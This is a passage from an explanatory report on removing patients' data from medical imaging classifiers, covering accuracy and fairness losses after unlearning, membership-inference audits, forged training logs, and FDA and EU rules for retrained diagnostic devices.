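1 / (1/107 + 1/30) ≈ 23

The experiments also differ from hospital practice. Most of the classification images came from MedMNIST, a collection of thumbnail-sized medical images. The main classifier had fewer than a million weights and, before any removal, classified only 64% of blood cells correctly, too few for hospital use. Most of the hospitals were simulated and had very uneven mixes of labels, which makes it harder to preserve accuracy when one leaves. None of the classification datasets consisted of chest X-rays, and the smallest requests removed random images instead of all the images of one patient. *Lethe* is good evidence that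 editing can go badly wrong, but it isn't a basis for predicting how much accuracy the pneumonia classifier would lose.

### More missed cancers at the same AUC

A classifier can miss more disease after training data is removed, even if its diagnostic AUC stays the same. In *Does Machine Unlearning Preserve Clinical Safety?*, Falcao and Cordeiro trained a classifier to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, then removed 20% of the training images from each class, which kept the balance between the classes the same. Every model had an AUC of 0.90 on new images.

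The counts below follow from the published percentages, for a test set of 392 malignant and 1,613 benign lesions.

| Method | Malignant lesions detected | Malignant lesions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 77% | 90 | 274 |
| Further training on the retain set | 71% | 114 | 210 |
| Random labels | 68% | 125 | 161 |
| SalUn | 72% | 110 | 194 |
| SalUn-CRA | 78% | 86 | 242 |

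With random labels, the classifier missed 35 more malignant lesions than the retrained model but raised 113 fewer false alarms, so it looks better if both kinds of error count equally. Falcao and Cordeiro also tried weighting a missed malignant lesion 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The weighted total then rises from 274 + 20 × 90 = 2,074 for the retrained model to 161 + 20 × 125 = 2,661 with random labels, an increase of 28%.

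Random labelling causes this problem because, with only two classes, a malignant image in the forget set can only be relabelled "benign". SalUn also uses random labels, so it has the same flaw. The researchers' own version, SalUn-CRA, trains the model to give uncertain predictions for the removed malignant images instead of classifying them as benign. But mislabelling can't be the whole explanation, because further training uses no false labels and still missed more malignant lesions than retraining.

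Since the AUC did not change, the edited models still ranked lesions about as well as before. But their scores had shifted, so more malignant lesions fell below the cut-off. A hospital could probably correct much of this by lowering the cut-off, but it would have to measure how many malignant lesions the model detects to notice the problem. The differences were much smaller on images of colon tissue, where every method detected 89% to 92% of malignant samples.

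In the same study, retraining without half the skin images lowered the AUC to 0.87, while the edited models stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. The edited models had presumably kept some of what they learned from the removed images. When an edited model is more accurate than the retrained one, a hospital should consider whether the removal was incomplete.

### Who bears the loss?

Chen and colleagues also examined whether editing affects some groups of patients more than others. They calculated the share of COVID-19 cases that the model detected in each ethnic group, then used the standard deviation of these rates to measure the gap between groups. They did the same for false alarms and for the share of patients the model classified as positive. With other models, they compared hospitals instead of ethnic groups, or predicted deaths and shock in intensive care instead of COVID-19.

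With 5% of the records removed, they report that existing editing methods widened these gaps by:

- 1% to 109% between ethnic groups in the COVID-19 model
- 4% to 115% between hospitals in a COVID-19 model trained on four hospital groups' data
- 2% to 88% and 4% to 71% between ethnic groups in models trained on two collections of US intensive care records.

The largest percentage increases started from small gaps. The 109% increase, for example, was a rise in the spread of false-alarm rates from 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points. The ranges also leave out cases where a gap narrowed. One method reduced the gap in detection rates at Portsmouth from 8.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

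Retraining did not always avoid the problem. Removing 10% of the records left a Portsmouth gap of 0.112 with retraining and 0.148 with gradient ascent. Some of the increase therefore came from the smaller training set or from chance, and the rest from gradient ascent.

Chance can strongly affect results in groups this small. One Oxford test set included only 44 Chinese patients among 18,499 people. About 10% of the set had COVID-19, so at the same rate only four or five of the Chinese patients would have had it. One missed case would lower the group's detection rate by at least 20 percentage points. The results are a good reason to check each group after an edit, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much accuracy a particular group would lose.

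The researchers' remedy, called fair unlearning, calculates one gradient for forgetting, one for accuracy on the retain set, and one for reducing differences between the predictions for different groups with the same diagnosis. Before updating the model's weights, the method removes any part of the forgetting gradient that points along, or directly against, the other two. Suppose a model has two weights, the accuracy gradient is (1, 0) and the forgetting gradient is (−3, 4). The −3 points directly against the accuracy gradient, so the method removes it and keeps (0, 4). It treats the fairness gradient in the same way, then adds the three gradients in chosen proportions.

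With 10% of the records removed, fair unlearning reduced the Portsmouth gap to 0.055, well below the retrained model's. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the edited model had extra training to reduce differences between groups. A hospital could also aim to reduce these differences when it retrains a model. Either way, it would need to know which group each retained patient belongs to, and many imaging datasets don't record ethnicity.

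Chen and colleagues also suggest limits for a model that is edited repeatedly. A fall in AUC of 3% to 5% would lead to closer monitoring, 5% to 10% to a review of whether to retrain, and more than 10% to immediate retraining. They say hospitals should adjust these limits. For the COVID-19 model, a 10% fall would mean an AUC of 0.792, while retraining kept it at 0.875, so the limits seem lenient where retraining is practical.

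### When patients with the same disease leave together

The COVID-19 study removed patients at random, but real withdrawals may cluster. For example, a newspaper story about a cancer dataset could prompt many cancer patients to withdraw at once. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of removal on a language model trained on the clinical notes of 8,820 patients in 11 disease groups. Because the model used notes rather than images, these results, too, apply to imaging only by analogy.

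The researchers removed the data of 5% to 25% of the patients, chosen at random or from a single disease group, and asked the model questions about those who remained. They scored the answers from 0 to 1. With two of the four methods, the score for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 after 5% of all patients were removed to about 0.37 after 25% were removed, while the score for patients with other diseases stayed at about 0.90 to 0.95. With the other two methods, which use gradient ascent, the score for the remaining cancer patients fell almost to zero.

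Most of the drop in scores was probably damage from the editing rather than an effect of having less data. The questions were about the remaining patients' own notes, which the model had already seen in training, and a model retrained on those notes would probably still answer well. Davoudi and colleagues did not retrain a model for comparison, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some loss of knowledge about cancer would be unsurprising, since the largest removal took out 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients.

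An imaging model could lose accuracy in a similar way. If an edit makes a classifier worse at recognising lung cancer in several hundred patients who withdrew, the classifier will probably also get worse at recognising it in others. Davoudi and colleagues warn that batches of deletion requests could harm the care of patients who never asked for deletion. However, their smallest batch was 441 patients, and they did not study single withdrawals.

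### One patient among 60,000

For the withdrawn patient in the running example, editing damage is the only loss the hospital group is likely to be able to measure. In the COVID-19 study, removing 1% of the records, about 860, lowered the retrained model's AUC by 0.004. One patient among 60,000 is about one six-hundredth of that share, so any effect would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between training runs. Removing one ordinary patient also can't noticeably change the mix of people in the retain set.

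The damage from editing depends on how much the edit changes the weights that other patients' diagnoses rely on, so it does not shrink in the same way. A careful edit might cause no measurable damage, but the group would have to test the classifier to find out. Editing would save the group about four hours of computing but add a risk that retraining doesn't have.

### Ten patients with a rare disease

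Removal can reduce accuracy more when data is scarce. Suppose ten of the 60,000 patients have a rare form of pneumonia that looks unlike the common ones. If one of them withdraws, the classifier loses a tenth of its examples of that disease. If all ten withdraw, even a perfectly retrained classifier can recognise the disease only as far as it resembles other forms of pneumonia.

It also matters whether patients with the rare form are more likely to withdraw than others. If each of the 60,000 patients has a 1% chance of withdrawing, the chance that all ten patients with the rare form stay is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If those ten are five times as likely to withdraw, perhaps because a membership inference attack can detect unusual patients more easily, the chance falls to 0.95^10, or about 60%.

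Editing the classifier's weights could further reduce its accuracy for patients whose data remains. The classifier probably uses many of the same weights for all ten patients' X-rays, so an edit that worsens its predictions for one of them may also worsen its predictions for the other nine and for future patients with the disease. Huang and Wang add that a method may wrongly change weights that matter for a rare disease.

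The overall AUC would hardly reveal any of this. Suppose the test set has 1,000 patients with pneumonia, two of whom have the rare form. AUC is the average, over the diseased patients, of the share of healthy patients whom each one outscores. If that share falls from 90% to 50% for the two rare patients, the AUC falls by only

(2 / 1,000) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.0008

Testing the rare form separately would help less than it seems, because two patients are too few to distinguish a real loss from chance.

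This is a hard request by Chen and Shu's criteria, which means the hospital group should retrain the model. Retraining would prevent the damage caused by editing the model but could not replace the missing examples. To replace them, the group would need scans from other consenting patients with the same disease.

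## How can anyone check that the patient's influence is gone?

For a single patient, the most reliable check is to confirm that the developers retrained the model without that patient's images. Tests on the finished model can show that removal failed, but can't prove that it worked. The best of these tests requires hundreds of extra models, so it takes far more computing than the retraining that editing the model is meant to avoid.

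### Why failing on the patient's scans is the wrong test

Singh and colleagues tested ways to remove two of ten people's data from a model that outlines the brain, and judged each method by how badly the model then did on those two people's scans. Their preferred method, random labels, cut the Dice score on those scans by 93% and kept 84% of the score on the other eight people's scans. They ranked the methods mainly by the gap between the two scores, treating a wider gap as better.

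A model retrained on the other eight people could normally still outline all ten brains, so its gap would be close to zero and it would rank near the bottom. The original model, from which nothing had been removed, had a gap of −0.02. The ranking therefore can't distinguish perfect removal from no removal, and it places large gaps highest, although retraining would almost never produce one. Singh and colleagues did not retrain a model for comparison, although it would have taken less than seven minutes, and they left membership inference attacks to future work.

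The failure can also reveal that the two people asked for their data to be removed. Someone who has one of their scans could run it through the edited model, see the model fail on an ordinary brain, and guess why.

A useful test has to compare the edited model with models that never saw the patient. Accuracy is often too coarse for this comparison. Chen and Shu found that on many imaging tasks, removing a hospital's data barely changes accuracy, so what has to be erased is any trace that the data was in the training set.

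### Testing one patient against retrained models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted the membership inference attack to this comparison. A standard attack asks whether a model was trained on a record. Theirs, called U-LiRA, asks whether a model was trained on the record and then edited to forget it, or never saw it. To apply it to the withdrawn patient, the hospital group would:

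1. train many classifiers on data that includes the patient, then edit each one to remove the patient
2. train equally many classifiers without the patient, as retrained references
3. show one of the patient's X-rays to all of them and convert each confidence in the correct label into a score, with the same formula as in the patient audit
4. fit one bell curve to the edited models' scores and another to the retrained models' scores
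5. calculate the same score for the classifier in use and read off the height of each curve at that point.

The attack then estimates

probability that the classifier was edited = edited height / (edited height + retrained height)

A result of 0.5 means the classifier's answer fits both explanations equally well. If the edit works perfectly, the two curves are identical and every result is 0.5.

Suppose the retrained models have a mean score of 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares an edit that removes too little with one that removes too much.

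| | Edit too weak | Edit too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the edited models | 3.2 (96% confidence) | 0.2 (55%) |
| Score of the classifier in use | 3.0 (95%) | 0.4 (60%) |
| Probability that it was edited | 77% | 99.8% |

The strong edit is easier to detect, although it would score better on a test that rewarded failure on the removed data. Hayes and colleagues saw this happen in a language model trained to memorise 100 random strings. After two passes of unlearning, they had trouble using their attack to tell whether the model had ever seen the strings. With more passes, the model's error on the strings became abnormally large, and by the tenth pass the attack worked as well as it had before any unlearning.

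### Why averages miss leaks

Most studies of unlearning use an attack that takes less computation and applies one rule to every record. The rule typically comes from a simple program trained to distinguish the model's outputs on removed records from its outputs on records it never saw.

A single cut-off for all patients works badly for unusual patients. In the earlier example, classifiers that never saw the patient with unusual anatomy gave that patient's X-ray a confidence of about 62%, and gave the routine chest about 94%. Suppose an edit leaves the unusual patient at 88%. The cut-off would clear this X-ray, because 88% is lower than the confidence for many chests the classifier has never seen. But 88% is suspiciously high compared with the 62% expected for this patient.

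Hayes and colleagues measured how much the single rule misses. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 small everyday photographs. They ran each unlearning method on every classifier 40 times, removing a different set of 200 photographs from the same category each time, which gave 10,240 edited models per method. They used half of these models to build the attack and the other half to test it. For each photograph, the attack used 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

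Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time, where 50% is chance. After the two most successful methods, SCRUB and one that pushes many weights towards zero, the single-rule attack was right less than 55% of the time. The per-photograph attack beat chance by two to three times as much. For example, if the single-rule attack were right 54% of the time, the per-photograph attack would be right about 58% to 62% of the time. The single-rule attack did worse even though it could be trained on labelled outputs from the model it was attacking.

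The classifiers in this experiment classified only 73% of new photographs correctly, partly because each trained on half the data and without the usual random alterations to the images. A carefully trained X-ray classifier might leak less about its training data. But both attacks targeted the same models, so the difference between their results is good evidence that the test that needs less computation underestimates leakage.

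Medical studies still rely on averages. *REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for removing patients' records from models that infer diseases from clinical notes, treats an attack accuracy close to 0.5 as a sign that the removed records "leave no detectable trace". Its smallest forget set has 64 records. If an attacker could recognise four of those with certainty and had to guess about the other 60, the attacker would be right about 34 of the 64 on average, or 53%, which would look reassuring even though four patients were fully exposed.

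Choosing the test records at random has a similar effect, because most records are hard to detect anyway. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead tested an attack on the most vulnerable records. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the attack still identified at least 20% of the targeted photographs, while wrongly flagging 1% of those never used in training. Random guessing with the same error rate would identify only 1%.

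Naderloui and colleagues also separate two questions that studies often merge: whether an outsider can tell that a record was removed, and whether the edited model behaves like a retrained one. If an edit made the pneumonia classifier less confident about every X-ray, the classifier would differ from a retrained one, but the withdrawn patient's X-ray might not stand out. The hospital group would then have protected the patient's privacy without meeting the definition of removal.

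Even a per-patient attack can miss a leak, so a failed attack is only partial evidence that the patient's influence is gone. U-LiRA assumes that the scores follow bell curves, but editing the model can change their shape. For one photograph, the attack was right 50.1% of the time with that assumption and 55.6% without it. In an invented example with two clusters of scores, dropping the assumption raised the attack's accuracy from about 58% to nearly 80%.

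### Asking the question another way

An auditor can test more in models that answer questions or write reports. In *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MedForget, from the chest X-rays and reports of 64 real patients, whom they assigned to eight invented institutions. They trained a model to answer questions such as what a section of a report said. They then used five editing methods to remove a quarter of the institutions, patients, imaging studies or report sections from the model.

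To recover the removed sections, the researchers added context to their questions, first naming the institution, then the patient, then the study. They scored the answers from 0 to 100, mostly for factual accuracy as judged by another AI model. The answers scored between 36 and 47 when the edit had removed only sections or studies, and between 33 and 41 when it had removed whole patients or institutions. Deleting one study leaves the patient's other studies, which often contain similar findings and can help the model reconstruct the missing text.

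Some of that score comes from guessing, because radiology reports are full of standard phrases. A model retrained without the removed institutions scored 19 on direct questions about them. The edited models scored 39 to 45, so they had clearly kept some of the removed information. It is less clear that the added context brought it back, since models with section-level edits scored 52 to 56 on direct questions about the removed sections, higher than in the attack itself.

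The comparison with retraining was even worse for multiple-choice questions. The retrained model answered 69% of those about the removed institutions correctly, and the edited models answered 98% to 99%. Meanwhile, the edited models' written answers about the institutions that stayed fell to between 48 and 54, compared with 98 for the retrained model. (The researchers had tuned every method to land in roughly that range, so gentler settings would have done less damage but also removed less.)

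The pneumonia classifier returns only a probability, so nobody can question it in this way. The nearest equivalent is to test it on the patient's other X-rays, including any taken after the six in the training set. Knolle and colleagues found that a memorised record can affect predictions on the same patient's later records, so checking only the original six could miss part of the patient's influence.

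### Forgotten material can return

Further training can restore what a model has lost. Chen and Shu removed the influence of every image with a certain label from their classifiers, then trained the edited models on those images again. After three passes, the models could predict the label again. The same happened with a model retrained from scratch without those images, because its early layers had already learned features that suited them.

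Quick relearning is therefore poor evidence that a removal failed. An auditor would have to show that the edited model learns the patient's images faster than a model retrained without them, and the difference would be hard to measure with six X-rays.

If another team adapts the edited classifier using an old copy of the training set that still includes the patient's images, the patient's influence returns and the earlier check no longer applies. The hospital group should check the list of training images again before each update.

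### Comparing the model before and after

Removing a patient's data can expose the patient to someone who has both versions of the model. If the old model classifies an X-ray with 99% confidence and the new one with 90%, while confidence on most other X-rays barely changes, the drop suggests that the patient's data was used in training and later removed. Either version alone might have revealed much less. Hospitals that installed the old model and later receive the new one could make this comparison.

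Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that uses a model's confidence in the correct label before and after removal to classify records as removed, retained or never used. Random guessing would classify a third of them correctly. When records were removed by full retraining, the attack classified 59%, 80% and 93% correctly on three collections of photographs.

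The attack worked better against retrained models than against those edited with SCRUB or gradient ascent. Editing leaves some of the removed records' influence in the model, so its answers for those records change less. A hospital that removes a patient's data more completely can therefore make the removal easier to detect.

The attack depended heavily on overfitting. When neither version was overfitted, it sorted only 38% and 41% correctly on the two collections tested. The smallest forget set was 0.1% of the training data, more than 30 times the share that the withdrawn patient's six X-rays make up. Chance differences between two training runs might well hide the effect of six images, unless those images show something unusual.

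Fu and colleagues also tested defences, using a small network retrained after the removal. The table shows the results for one collection of photographs.

| Defence | Records sorted correctly | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% |
| Show only the predicted label | 53% | 68% |
| Dropout | 44% | 63% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 5) | 35% | 50% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which reduces overfitting. Fu and colleagues consider it the best compromise, but losing five percentage points of accuracy would be serious in a diagnostic model. Showing only the predicted label does not reduce accuracy, but doctors would no longer see how confident the classifier is. The hospital group could also withdraw every copy of the old version and remove the patient's data during a routine update that adds new patients, so that many predictions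 change at once.

### What happens to the patients who stay?

Removing some patients' data can make the remaining patients easier to detect. Fu and colleagues ran an existing membership attack on the retained photographs before and after a full retraining. On one collection, the share it correctly identified as training data rose from 80% to more than 90%. They attribute the rise to the model fitting the remaining records more closely once it no longer has to fit the removed ones.

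That percentage counts only correct identifications, so it would also rise if the attack labelled more records of every kind as training data. Fu and colleagues report that the model's outputs for retained and never-used records moved further apart, which supports their explanation. But removing one patient from 60,000 barely changes the pneumonia classifier's task, so retraining is unlikely to have a noticeable effect of this kind.

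Editing is a greater concern because many methods train the model further on the retained patients' data. Hayes and colleagues found that SCRUB and the method that pushes weights towards zero each made more than half of the retained photographs easier to detect. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retained photographs did so for nearly 70% of them. They suggest using differential privacy when training further on retained data.

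Removing a patient's data may most affect the remaining patients who resemble them. An earlier study, which Fu and colleagues cite, found that removing the most exposed records from a training set made some previously safe records vulnerable. If one of ten patients with a rare form of pneumonia is removed, the classifier has to rely more on each of the other nine. An audit of an edit should therefore include some retained patients, especially those with the same disease.

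### Why the weights can't prove deletion

All these tests assume that the developer is honest. A patient or regulator who doubts that might ask to inspect the model's weights or training log. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that neither can show whether the developer removed the patient's influence, because training with or without the patient's data can produce the same weights.

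Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Suppose the model has one weight and a batch holds two X-rays. The patient's X-ray has a gradient of 0.6 and someone else's has a gradient of 0.2, so the average is 0.4. Two X-rays from other patients, with gradients of 0.5 and 0.3, have the same average and would move the weight by the same amount.

A training log lists the batch and the weights at each step, and a checker repeats steps to see whether the listed batch produces the listed weights. The checker has to allow small differences because rounding varies between computers. A dishonest developer could therefore keep the old model, find substitute batches that produce nearly the same steps, and list those wherever the patient's images appeared. The log would then describe a training run without the patient, even though the model had not changed.

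For the pneumonia classifier, ten passes in batches of 100 images make 20,000 steps, and at most 60 of them involve the patient. A checker who repeated 100 steps chosen at random would miss all 60 about 74% of the time:

(1 − 60 / 20,000)^100 ≈ 0.74

Later work disputes how practical forging is. A substitute batch has to match the gradient for every weight in the network, and a real network has millions. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences, so a checker could spot a forged step, but only by repeating it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculated that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen record is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute, so forging would require deliberately engineered data.

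Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of unlearning must be about the procedure used. The procedure must remove the patient's influence, and the developer must provide evidence of having carried it out correctly. Retraining without the patient's data removes that influence by definition, so an auditor only needs to confirm that the retraining was done correctly. If the developer edits the existing model instead, an auditor could confirm every step and still not know whether those steps removed the patient's influence.

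An auditor of the hospital group could repeat the training run from the saved weights in about four hours, or watch the group carry it out. Forging a log would save the group so little computing that it would hardly be worth the risk. Developers have more reason to forge a log when a model takes thousands of GPU-hours to train, and the run is also harder for an auditor to repeat. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for such checks, which let a developer prove that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing the training data.

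No such proof would reveal a second copy of the patient's X-ray filed under another code, so the auditor would still have to search the training images for duplicates.

### What it costs to audit one patient

A full per-patient audit of an edit makes little sense for the hospital group because it would cost far more than retraining. Training 128 edited and 128 retrained classifiers, as in Hayes and colleagues' experiment, would take 256 runs of four hours each. Those 1,024 GPU-hours would cost about $3,000 at the assumed price of $3 an hour, while retraining once takes four hours and costs $12. For the larger of the two CT models, the audit would take more than a million GPU-hours and cost about $3.5 million, compared with $13,500 for retraining.

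The audit also raises a problem of consent, because the group would have to train half of the classifiers on the patient's X-rays before the edit. The group would therefore use the data 128 more times after the patient had asked it to stop.

The group could avoid some of this by training a shared pool of classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, before anyone withdraws. About half the classifiers would be trained on any given patient's data. After a request, the group would still have to apply the edit to each of those classifiers. If an edit takes ten minutes, 128 edits take 21 hours, about five times as long as retraining. The pool would also hold the patient's influence, so the group would have to delete or retrain the affected classifiers afterwards.

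Cheaper audits are more useful for finding bad edits than for approving good ones.

| Check | Extra computing | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack rule for all removed patients | Minutes | The edit leaves obvious traces | Whether a few patients are still exposed |
| Comparison with existing models that never saw the patient | Minutes | The classifier's confidence is unusual for this patient | Whether a subtler trace remains |
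| Full test of the editing method on stand-in patients | About 1,000 GPU-hours, plus the edits | The method fails for some kinds of patient | Whether it worked for this patient |

The single-rule attack needs many removed records, so one patient's six X-rays are too few. It can still help the group choose between removal methods, because Hayes and colleagues found that it ranked them in much the same order as the stronger attack did.

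For the second check, the group may already have a suitable model, such as a version trained before the patient's first X-ray or a public model from another hospital. If those models give the X-ray a confidence of about 90% and the edited classifier gives it 99%, the edit has probably failed. A confidence of 90% from the edited classifier would be reassuring but weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on chance. Hayes and colleagues tested one photograph on 100 models that had all unlearned it and differed only in the order of their training batches. Their attack usually gave a high probability that the photograph had been in the training data, but for ten of the models it wrongly indicated that the photograph had not been.

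Testing the method on stand-ins is the most informative of the three. The group would choose the stand-ins from consenting patients or a public dataset, including people with rare diseases and unusual anatomy. The result would show how often the edit fails and for whom, and the group could reuse it for later requests until the model or the method changed substantially. The developer of a large CT model could not afford to run this test on the full model, only on a smaller one. But larger models tend to expose more patients, so an edit that passed on the smaller model could still fail on the one hospitals use.

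## What must be tested again before the changed model is used on patients?

A classifier whose weights have been changed by retraining or editing must be tested again before doctors use it. The tests should measure how well it ranks patients, how accurate its probabilities are, and how many diseased patients it catches at the cut-off in use. They should also check whether it has got worse for any important patient group, scanner type or hospital. For a classifier with a diagnostic AUC of 0.90, ruling out a loss of more than 0.02 takes roughly 400 to 1,000 patients with the disease and as many without it. A regulator may also have to review the change before release, depending on how much it could affect diagnosis. In the United States, the maker can ask the regulator to approve such changes in advance.

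### New weights make a changed device

Software that diagnoses disease from images is generally a medical device in both the United States and the European Union. Removing a patient's data changes the model's weights, even if the code stays the same, so the same X-ray can produce a different probability. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) treats every software modification as a design change, even if the maker calls it a patch or a tweak. The maker has to check that the changed device works as intended and document the change, whether or not the FDA reviews it.

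The device's manufacturer is responsible for these duties. The hospital group supplies its pneumonia classifier to other hospitals, so the examples below treat the group as a manufacturer whose classifier the FDA has cleared. A hospital that bought its classifier would need the supplier to make and test the change.

### When does the FDA have to review the change?

Many diagnostic programs reach the US market through a *510(k)*, a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse. The FDA provides questions for deciding whether a change meets this standard, and the table applies them to retraining the classifier without one patient.

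| Question | Likely answer for one patient | What a yes usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? | No, because the classifier's outputs change too | Document the change |
| Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | No, because the classifier already met it | Document the change |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not control? | Probably not | New 510(k) |
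| Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? | Probably not | New 510(k) |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | Probably not | New 510(k) |

The answers could change if a whole hospital withdrew its data, including most of the examples of a disease. If the group's risk assessment concluded that this removal could significantly weaken diagnosis, the group would need a new 510(k) even if the retrained classifier passed every test, because the rule concerns what a change *could* do. Unexpected test results can also lead to a new 510(k), because the group then has to go through the questions again.

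The group must also compare each new version with the one in its most recent 510(k), not just with the previous update, so several small losses can add up to a change that needs review.

If the group retrains the model to remove one patient among 60,000, it has a reasonable argument for documenting the change without a new submission. But the FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a 510(k) even if the maker's performance claims stay the same, and retraining from scratch replaces every weight. Editing the model instead may leave most weights close to their old values, but that is a weak reason to skip review because some edits that removed little data have ruined classifiers. The group can ask the FDA's review division before deciding whether to submit.

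High-risk devices go through a stricter process called premarket approval. Their makers generally need the FDA's approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

### Can a change plan cover patient removal?

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker obtain permission for specified changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into US device law in December 2022. If the FDA authorises a plan along with the device, the maker can later carry out the changes in it without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

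- a *description of modifications*, listing each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards
- a *modification protocol*, setting out the data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and update procedures
- an *impact assessment*, weighing the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes should be intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and they must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's examples include retraining on new data to improve performance and adding new makes of scanner. Makers remove a patient's data for privacy, so removal fits these examples imperfectly. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the maker could reasonably describe the aim as maintaining performance while the training data changes. The FDA also asks makers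 whether they will remove data that is obsolete or no longer needed, and by what criteria.

The simplest approach is probably a plan for regular retraining, since the FDA accepts a fixed schedule as a possible trigger. If the group retrained every quarter, each run could leave out the patients who had withdrawn since the last one. A plan for editing the model would be harder to justify because the effect of an edit depends on the method, its settings and the data removed.

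The table shows how the group might fill in the protocol. The limits are only illustrations, and the FDA would have to accept them.

| Part of the protocol | Points the FDA raises | Possible rule for the pneumonia classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Criteria for removing data and protection against malicious deletion | Verify each request, then remove all the patient's images; no more than 1% of patients, or 10% of those with any listed disease, in total |
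| Retraining | What triggers it and which parts of the model change | Every three months, with the same program and settings |
| Performance evaluation | Pass marks, and comparison with both the original and the latest version | AUC no more than 0.02 below either version, with separate limits for sensitivity and calibration |
| Update procedures | How updates reach users, monitoring and rollback | The same update for every hospital, with a fallback version that also excludes the patient |

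A removal that exceeded these limits would probably need a new submission. If the group did not follow the plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could try to seize it or get a court order.

The FDA advises the maker to commit in the plan not to release a version that fails its tests for reasons connected with the plan. This is awkward for patient removal because, if the retrained classifier failed, the group would have to keep using the old one, which is still influenced by the patient's data, or stop using the classifier until a new version passed.

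Buyers can look for existing plans in the public summaries of authorised devices, where the FDA recommends that makers describe the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements. By late 2024, most of the submissions with plans that the FDA had reviewed were for machine-learning devices. A plan that covers retraining on additional data does not necessarily allow the maker to remove patients' data, so buyers should ask whether it does.

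Even an authorised plan would not prove that removal worked. Porter and colleagues note that neither the FDA's guidance on these plans nor the EU's AI Act sets a concrete standard for demonstrating effective unlearning. The performance tests show whether the new version is safe to use, but the group still needs separate evidence that the patient's influence is gone.

### Changes under European law

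The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by national authorities, to assess most diagnostic software. If the notified body has assessed the device's technical file, the maker generally needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. Hospitals that make a device and use it only in-house can be exempt from most of the regulation, but the group would lose that exemption if it supplied its classifier to other organisations.

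The AI Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The original 2024 text defines this as a change after release that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A maker that described patient removal in its original documentation, with limits and tests, would have a good argument that a later removal was planned. The Act expressly exempts predetermined changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release, but it's unclear whether this covers a classifier that its maker retrains every few months.

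These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, and the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but the final agreement kept them fully within it, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

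A classifier already on the market before the rules start may remain exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The better argument is that retraining without one patient's data isn't a significant design change, because the network, program and settings stay the same and the data is almost the same. It would be much harder to argue this about adding a new set of removable weights for each hospital.

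Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expects a single integrated assessment to cover both sets of rules. Existing notified bodies for medical devices can assess compliance with the AI Act, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, before the duties begin, so the group should check that its notified body will have the right designation when they do.

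The rules may also change again. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

### Ranking, probabilities and the cut-off

Porter and colleagues note that there is no agreed set of tests for a model after unlearning. Until there is one, they suggest setting a minimum score and a maximum fall from the previous version in advance, then repeating a standard set of checks after every removal. For the pneumonia classifier, the group might require a diagnostic AUC of at least 0.88 and a fall of no more than 0.02.

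AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks patients. If an edit halved every probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who used to see 80% for a patient would now see 40%. The group therefore also has to test *calibration*, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often patients have pneumonia. Among patients given a probability of about 20%, about 20 in 100 should have it. The group can sort test patients into bands by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of patients whose pneumonia was confirmed.

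The *operating threshold* is the probability above which the classifier reports disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients scored above it, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients scored below it. In Falcao and Cordeiro's experiment on skin lesions, the model edited with random labels missed more cancers than the retrained one, although both had the same AUC. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was also close, at 0.79 for the edited model and 0.80 for the retrained one, because the edited model's higher specificity offset most of the difference in sensitivity.

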